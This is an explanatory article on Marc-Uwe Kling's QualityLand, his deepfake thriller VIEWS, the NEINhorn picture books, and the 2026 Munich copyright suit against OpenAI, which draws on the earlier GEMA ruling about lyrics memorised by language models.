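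HBO announced a television series based on *QualityLand* in March 2019, with Mike Judge, co-creator of its comedy *Silicon Valley*, in charge. *Publishers Weekly* described it as "already in production", and SFcrowsnest's January 2020 review, *Qualityland by Marc-Uwe Kling (book review)*, expected it on television soon. The American publisher's author page, *Marc-Uwe Kling*, also lists it as in production, but the biography on Kling's own website, *Marc-Uwe Kling*, says only that HBO is planning it. More than seven years after the announcement, there is no sign of a broadcast, so HBO has probably shelved the project.

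### Is it a good novel?

English-language reviewers mostly enjoyed *QualityLand*, and several compared Kling to Douglas Adams, the author of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. BookBrowse's reviewer laughed from the first page and was alarmed by how close the satire came to real politics. A politician in the novel, for example, responds to falling voter turnout by no longer publishing the figures. Salon Futura's reviewer also laughed out loud, but thought some women might find the book's male gaze tiresome.

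Critics mainly complained about the novel's construction. McLary, in *QualityLand by Marc-Uwe Kling*, found a series of mildly funny set pieces with little to connect them, and thought Kling had wasted the comic potential of an election between a human and an android. Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, quotes a critic who called the novel a "hit-and-miss riff on capitalist ills" and attributed its structure to Kling's work as a stand-up. Kirkus Reviews, in *QualityLand*, praised the political satire but found the characters not particularly likeable.

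These critics have a point, since Kling had spent more than a decade writing pieces that had to work in five minutes. The short, self-contained scenes suit a story about people who deal with one notification after another, but they leave little room for Peter to develop.

Goodman objects that Kling stages a problem well and then has a character explain it. The old man's lecture on monopolies is a good example. Such explanations slow the story down, though they also make the novel unusually easy to teach from.

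### QualityLand in the classroom

*Marc-Uwe Kling*, a worksheet from a centre for religious education in Heilsbronn, Bavaria, pairs an extract with a short introduction. It explains that QualityLand's founders originally meant to call the country "Equality Land" but decided against equality.

In the bpb podcast, which he recorded in 2023, Muuß-Merholz plays scenes from the audiobooks and asks experts how close they are to reality. He often begins by asking what his guests would like to have from Kling's world. In bpb's *Digitale Überwachung*, the digital-rights campaigner Leena Simon chooses the self-driving cars, which anyone can summon for a flat fee, but she doubts that programmers can write good software for moral dilemmas that philosophers have never solved. She thinks Kling invented nothing and only took existing technology a little further. She sometimes even finds the novel too optimistic.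 One of her examples is that a DNA test can make a person identifiable even if only a distant relative took it.

Thomas Ramge, a technology writer with a doctorate on automated decisions, disagrees. In bpb's *KI und Roboter*, he responds to a scene about mass unemployment from the sequel. He argues that two decades of digitisation had not reduced the number of jobs, and that people freed from routine work by machines will invent new things that only humans can do. He would like someone to write a counter-story in which machines give people more power over their lives. His argument assumes that there will always be enough work that machines can't do. The labour shortages of 2023 are weak evidence for this because AI has advanced so far since then.

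bpb's *Drohnen, Killerroboter und Cyberangriffe* starts from the sequel's Third World War, in which algorithms decide about war and peace. The science journalist Thomas Reintjes says that humans still decide whether to use autonomous weapons, and recalls how a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles one night in September 1983. The officer on duty didn't trust the computer, judged the report a false alarm and probably prevented a nuclear war.

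## What has he written and done since QualityLand?

In June 2024, four years after *QualityLand 2.0*, Kling published his first thriller, *VIEWS*, a police procedural of just over 200 pages set in roughly present-day Berlin. An unnamed German reviewer, quoted on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's page for the book, was glad to see Kling's more serious side and wanted to leave the book on politicians' pillows.

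### A thriller about a viral video

Sixteen-year-old Lena Palmer disappears. Three days later, a video of masked, dark-skinned men raping her goes viral. Yasira Saad, a chief inspector at the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the single mother of a girl Lena's age, has to find Lena and identify the men. She questions Lena's father, boyfriend and friends but makes no progress. Meanwhile, violent demonstrations break out in German cities, and a far-right group called Aktiver Heimatschutz ("Active Homeland Protection") quickly gains support. Yasira has to reach the men before a lynch mob does.

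The group's name probably reminds German readers of the Thüringer Heimatschutz, a neo-Nazi network of the 1990s. Its members included the three people who later formed the National Socialist Underground, a terrorist cell that murdered ten people.

With no leads left, Yasira begins to wonder whether the video is a deepfake, made or altered with AI to pass for a real recording. Publishers Weekly's *Views* (2026) says she suspects it was "doctored by someone with a political agenda". If she is right, most of her work so far has been useless. Detectives usually use details in a recording, such as a voice, a tattoo or the view from a window, to find the person or the place. In a deepfake, neither the men nor the room may exist. The suspects would then be whoever gains from the anger about the men in the video. Lena would still be missing, though, and a police officer's doubts wouldn't persuade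 the people on the streets to go home.

The title of Kling's *Views* refers to the number of times people have watched a video, and in English it also means opinions. The subtitle of the Dutch edition (2025) imitates the warnings on social networks: "Sensitive content. Are you sure you want to read this book?" A reader who continues is acting like the millions of people in the story who click on the video.

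The English edition came out on 19 May 2026. *Publishers Weekly* praised the pace and the observations about the conflicting pressures on the police. It called the finale unsatisfying because Kling gives up thrills for a critique of technology, though it found the critique "trenchant". GeekDad's *‘Views’ by Marc-Uwe Kling* called the book "vital reading". The reviewer would have preferred a safer ending but admitted that this one made him think harder about the rest. Neither review reveals who made the video. Wilson (2026), in *4-Star Review*, was also favourable but found the German investigative process a bit complicated.

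The complaint about the finale resembles one critics made about *QualityLand*, where characters stop to explain monopolies and algorithms. Such explanations probably hurt a thriller more than a satire, because a thriller's readers are waiting to find out what happened.

GeekDad's British reviewer saw parallels with the aftermath of the Southport murders. On 29 July 2024, a few weeks after the German edition appeared, a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. People online gave the attacker, who was born in Cardiff, a false name and claimed he was an asylum seeker who had come by boat. Riots followed in many English towns, and rioters attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers.

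Those riots support Kling's picture of how quickly a crime can turn into a campaign against immigrants. They also weaken the idea that deepfakes are the main danger, because a made-up name was enough. AI would still make such lies more convincing, because people who watch a fake video can think they have seen the crime themselves instead of having to take a stranger's word for it.

The premise of Kling's *VIEWS* was slightly ahead of the technology in 2024. OpenAI had shown its video generator Sora four months before the book came out but had not yet released it to the public. By the time the English edition appeared, anyone could make realistic short videos with AI, so new readers may read it as a novel about current events.

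### A fantasy detective story and the picture books

Kling had already tried a gentler form of crime fiction in *Der Spurenfinder* ("The Trackfinder", 2023), a fantasy detective story for families that he wrote with Johanna and Luise Kling. A famous investigator has retired with his twin children to a sleepy village, where a murder takes place. Bernd Kissel, who draws the kangaroo comic strip, illustrated the book.

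His books for younger children, many of them illustrated by Astrid Henn, have reached more people than either crime story. In *Der Tag, an dem die Oma das Internet kaputt gemacht hat* ("The Day Grandma Broke the Internet", 2018), a grandmother clicks the mouse twice and the internet stops working all over the world. Unable to go online, her family ends up spending the day together. The book's joke about dependence on technology is much kinder than anything in *QualityLand*.

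The most successful is *Das NEINhorn* (2019), which had sold almost a million copies according to the author's note in Schweitzer Online's listing. The title adds an N to *Einhorn*, the German for unicorn, to make "no-nicorn". The unicorn doesn't feel at home in the sugary Heart Forest and says no to everything, so it leaves for Nirgends ("nowhere"). There it meets a raccoon, a dog and a princess, whose names are also puns. The WASbär is a *Waschbär* (raccoon) who keeps asking "*Was?*" ("What?"). The NAhUND is a *Hund* (dog) who responds to everything with "*Na und?*" ("So what?").

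The name KönigsDOCHter is *Königstochter* (king's daughter) with *doch* in the middle. German speakers use *doch* to contradict a negative, much as an English-speaking child might answer "No, it isn't!" with "Yes, it is!" The KönigsDOCHter and the NEINhorn can therefore argue forever with one word each. Kling had used the same comic pairing for the kangaroo and Marc-Uwe, who need only a sentence each to start a quarrel.

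Besides adding to the comedy, these names became useful to Kling's lawyers in 2026, because it is very unlikely that anybody else would invent the same four characters independently.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On 19 August 2026 Kling, Henn and their Hamburg publisher Carlsen sued OpenAI Ireland Ltd., the Dublin company that operates ChatGPT in Europe, at the Munich Regional Court I. The German arm of the Bonnier group, which owns both Carlsen and Ullstein, is supporting them.

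The plaintiffs say that even the simplest prompts make ChatGPT produce NEINhorn stories with the essential creative elements of the books. An English version of their announcement, from the International Publishers Association, calls the chatbot's pictures "virtually indistinguishable" from Henn's. The plaintiffs also object that ChatGPT suggests further stories and pictures without being asked, and that these include the books' other characters and places.

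ChatGPT offers complete, print-ready layouts with a cover, Carlsen's logo and a false ISBN. The copyright page lists Kling as author, Henn as illustrator and Carlsen as copyright holder. Christian Schumacher-Gebler, the head of Bonnier's German business, said this would be almost funny if it weren't so serious.

Carlsen concludes from the closeness of the copies that OpenAI trained its language and image models on the books unlawfully, and that the models have memorised them. A model has memorised a training text or picture if it has stored enough of it to reproduce it closely. The plaintiffs want OpenAI to stop using the works without a licence, disclose what it has done and pay damages.

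Kling pointed out that anyone who illegally downloads a single film or book faces a severe penalty, and said that "OpenAI simply steals art and culture from all over the world". He added that the NEINhorn had only one word for that. Henn also used the word theft. In ZDFheute's *Rechte verletzt? "NEINhorn"-Verlag Carlsen klagt gegen OpenAI* (2026), she compared the training to stealing a company's trade secrets and selling them on the darknet.

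Schumacher-Gebler said that Bonnier's publishing houses use AI software in many areas themselves, but that he objects to AI companies breaking copyright law. In his own statement, Kling attacks the way OpenAI obtained its material but does not reject AI as such.

Penguin Random House had filed a similar suit at the same court on 27 March 2026, over Ingo Siegner's children's books about a small dragon called Kokosnuss ("coconut"). By 21 August the court had not set a hearing date for either case, according to *Carlsen Verlag verklagt OpenAI* (2026), a report in the title-protection trade paper Titelschutzanzeiger. Neither that report nor ZDFheute's includes a reply from OpenAI. The best guide to its likely defence is a case about song lyrics that it lost at the same court nine months earlier.

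### The ruling on song lyrics

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine German songs. They included Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", a huge party hit, and Rolf Zuckowski's "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei", which German children sing before Christmas. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a certain song were, and it gave the words, sometimes exactly and sometimes with changes. ChatGPT did not search the web, so it could not have taken the lyrics from a website at that moment.

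The court ruled mostly for GEMA on 11 November 2025. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describes a dispute over what a language model contains. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training. It produces text by repeatedly calculating which word or part of a word is likely to come next. When the same lyrics appear many times in the training data, because many websites carry them, the model can give each next word such a high probability that it reproduces the lyrics.

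OpenAI accepted that its training data had included the nine lyrics but denied that the model stored them. It argued that the model's parameters reflect patterns from the whole training set, and that nobody can point to the ones that contain "Atemlos". Every earlier technology, it said, had some identifiable set of data that represented the work, even when a file was fragmented. It also argued that the probabilities that produce a song arise only when somebody enters a prompt.

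The judges decided that a model contains a copy of a work if the work is fixed somewhere in its parameters and people can make it readable again with technical help, even if there is no separate, identifiable file. They compared the original lyrics with the answers to simple prompts, and the similarity convinced them that this was the case. On this view, a language model can itself be an illegal copy, even when nobody is using it.

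OpenAI also relied on an exception in German copyright law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The exception lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the rightsholder has objected. The court accepted that it covers the copies a company makes when it assembles its training data, but ruled that it doesn't cover copies that remain in the model, because those no longer serve to prepare an analysis. The judges said the clear wording of the law ruled out a more "technology- and innovation-friendly interpretation" (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

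That part of the ruling is less favourable to Kling than the rest. Even if he is right that OpenAI took "art and culture from all over the world", much of that may have been legal under German law, as long as the works were lawfully accessible and nobody had objected in the proper form. He has a better case over what OpenAI's models output.

OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the outputs. It said GEMA had provoked them by trying prompts several times and by setting up custom versions of ChatGPT as "experts in song lyrics" that were told they knew every lyric. The judges agreed that a user who provokes an output can become responsible for it, but held that simple questions don't count as provocation. They found OpenAI liable because it had chosen the training data and built the model.

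The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, reveal how much it had earned from them and compensate GEMA. Each violation could cost up to 250,000 euros. OpenAI had warned that an order against the models themselves might force it to shut down its service in Germany, since nobody knew how to remove one particular text from a model.

The ruling isn't final. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the law firm Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending in its case overview, *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The law professor Förster (2026) notes in lecture slides from April that some legal scholars agree with the finding that the model contains a copy. The judges who made the ruling considered the law so clear that they did not refer the case to the European Court of Justice, although a Hungarian case raising similar questions was already before it.

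On 31 July 2026 the same chamber again ruled largely for GEMA, this time against the music generator Suno. The judgment, LG München I (2026), also forbids Suno to copy the songs for training in the United States. If higher courts uphold this, an AI company couldn't avoid German copyright claims simply by training its models in America. The Suno ruling isn't final either.

### How much does the ruling help the NEINhorn?

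The two wins for GEMA make Munich an attractive place to sue, but the NEINhorn case differs from both. ChatGPT reproduced existing lyrics, which GEMA's lawyers could compare with the originals line by line. The NEINhorn plaintiffs describe stories that resemble Kling's in their essential elements, so at least some seem to be new stories about his characters. Copyright can protect a distinctive character, but not the mere idea of a unicorn that says no. Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed that characters can be protected in a 2013 case about Pippi Longstocking, though the supermarket that had advertised a Pippi costume won the copyright part of the dispute.

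Kling's odd names help here, because a story with a NEINhorn, a WASbär, a NAhUND and a KönigsDOCHter copies far more of his work than an idea.

They are weaker evidence that the models have memorised his books, because reviews and online shops also name the characters and summarise the plot, and a model could learn enough from those pages to write a new NEINhorn story. Long passages of Kling's text would be much stronger evidence. Henn's pictures may be too, because a written summary can't teach a model exactly how she draws, although the covers are widely available online. OpenAI could still be liable for what ChatGPT produces even if the court finds no copy of the books in the model.

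The false ISBN has a similar weakness, because a stored copy of the book would contain the real number. A false one makes the output look like a counterfeit, which is bad for OpenAI, but ChatGPT apparently produced a number in the usual ISBN format. OpenAI made this kind of argument against GEMA, saying that most of the altered lyrics were inventions rather than copies, but it lost because the songs were still recognisable.

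Kling may also find it hard to win a claim over the page that names him as the author of a book he didn't write. The court dismissed only one part of GEMA's case, the complaint that ChatGPT violated the real songwriters' personality rights by attributing distorted lyrics to them.

OpenAI's argument about provocation looks weaker than it did in the GEMA case. If ChatGPT proposes the next story, adds the other characters and offers to lay out the book, the user has done little more than agree. Much will depend on the exact prompts and on whether the plaintiffs switched off web search as GEMA's lawyers did.

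The situation also resembles the made-to-order classics in *QualityLand*, though the works of Jane Austen and Franz Kafka are out of copyright.

### A new kangaroo book and an animated film

Kling has meanwhile returned to his kangaroo stories with *Die Känguru-Rebellion* ("The Kangaroo Rebellion"), the fifth volume and the first since *Die Känguru-Apokryphen* in 2018. He is promoting it with stage readings, as he did the earlier volumes. An English ticket page for one of the readings, *Marc-Uwe Kling*, advertises a new kangaroo and "no fake news", and describes the animal as fed up with the state of the world and starting a rebellion.

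The same page contains the baffling sentence "The conditions give you conditions." The German original probably plays on *Zustände*, which means "conditions", and *Zustände kriegen*, which means "to have a fit". A person or a program translated it word for word, which lost the joke.

Kling is an author, director, musician and podcast host whose books have sold nearly ten million copies, according to the author's note for the English edition of *VIEWS* at Schweitzer Online. His next film as a director is an animated adaptation of *Das NEINhorn*, which opens in German cinemas on 1 January 2027. He is directing it with Johannes Weiland and Michael Sieber and wrote the screenplay with Marcus Sauermann, according to Kabarett-News' *Marc-Uwe Klings NEINhorn kommt ins Kino* (2026). The cast includes the actresses Karoline Herfurth and Nora Tschirner, the comedian Carolin Kebekus, the Kabarett pianist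 Bodo Wartke and Torsten Sträter, who also started out at poetry slams. Kling, who has voiced the kangaroo since 2008, also voices the NEINhorn.
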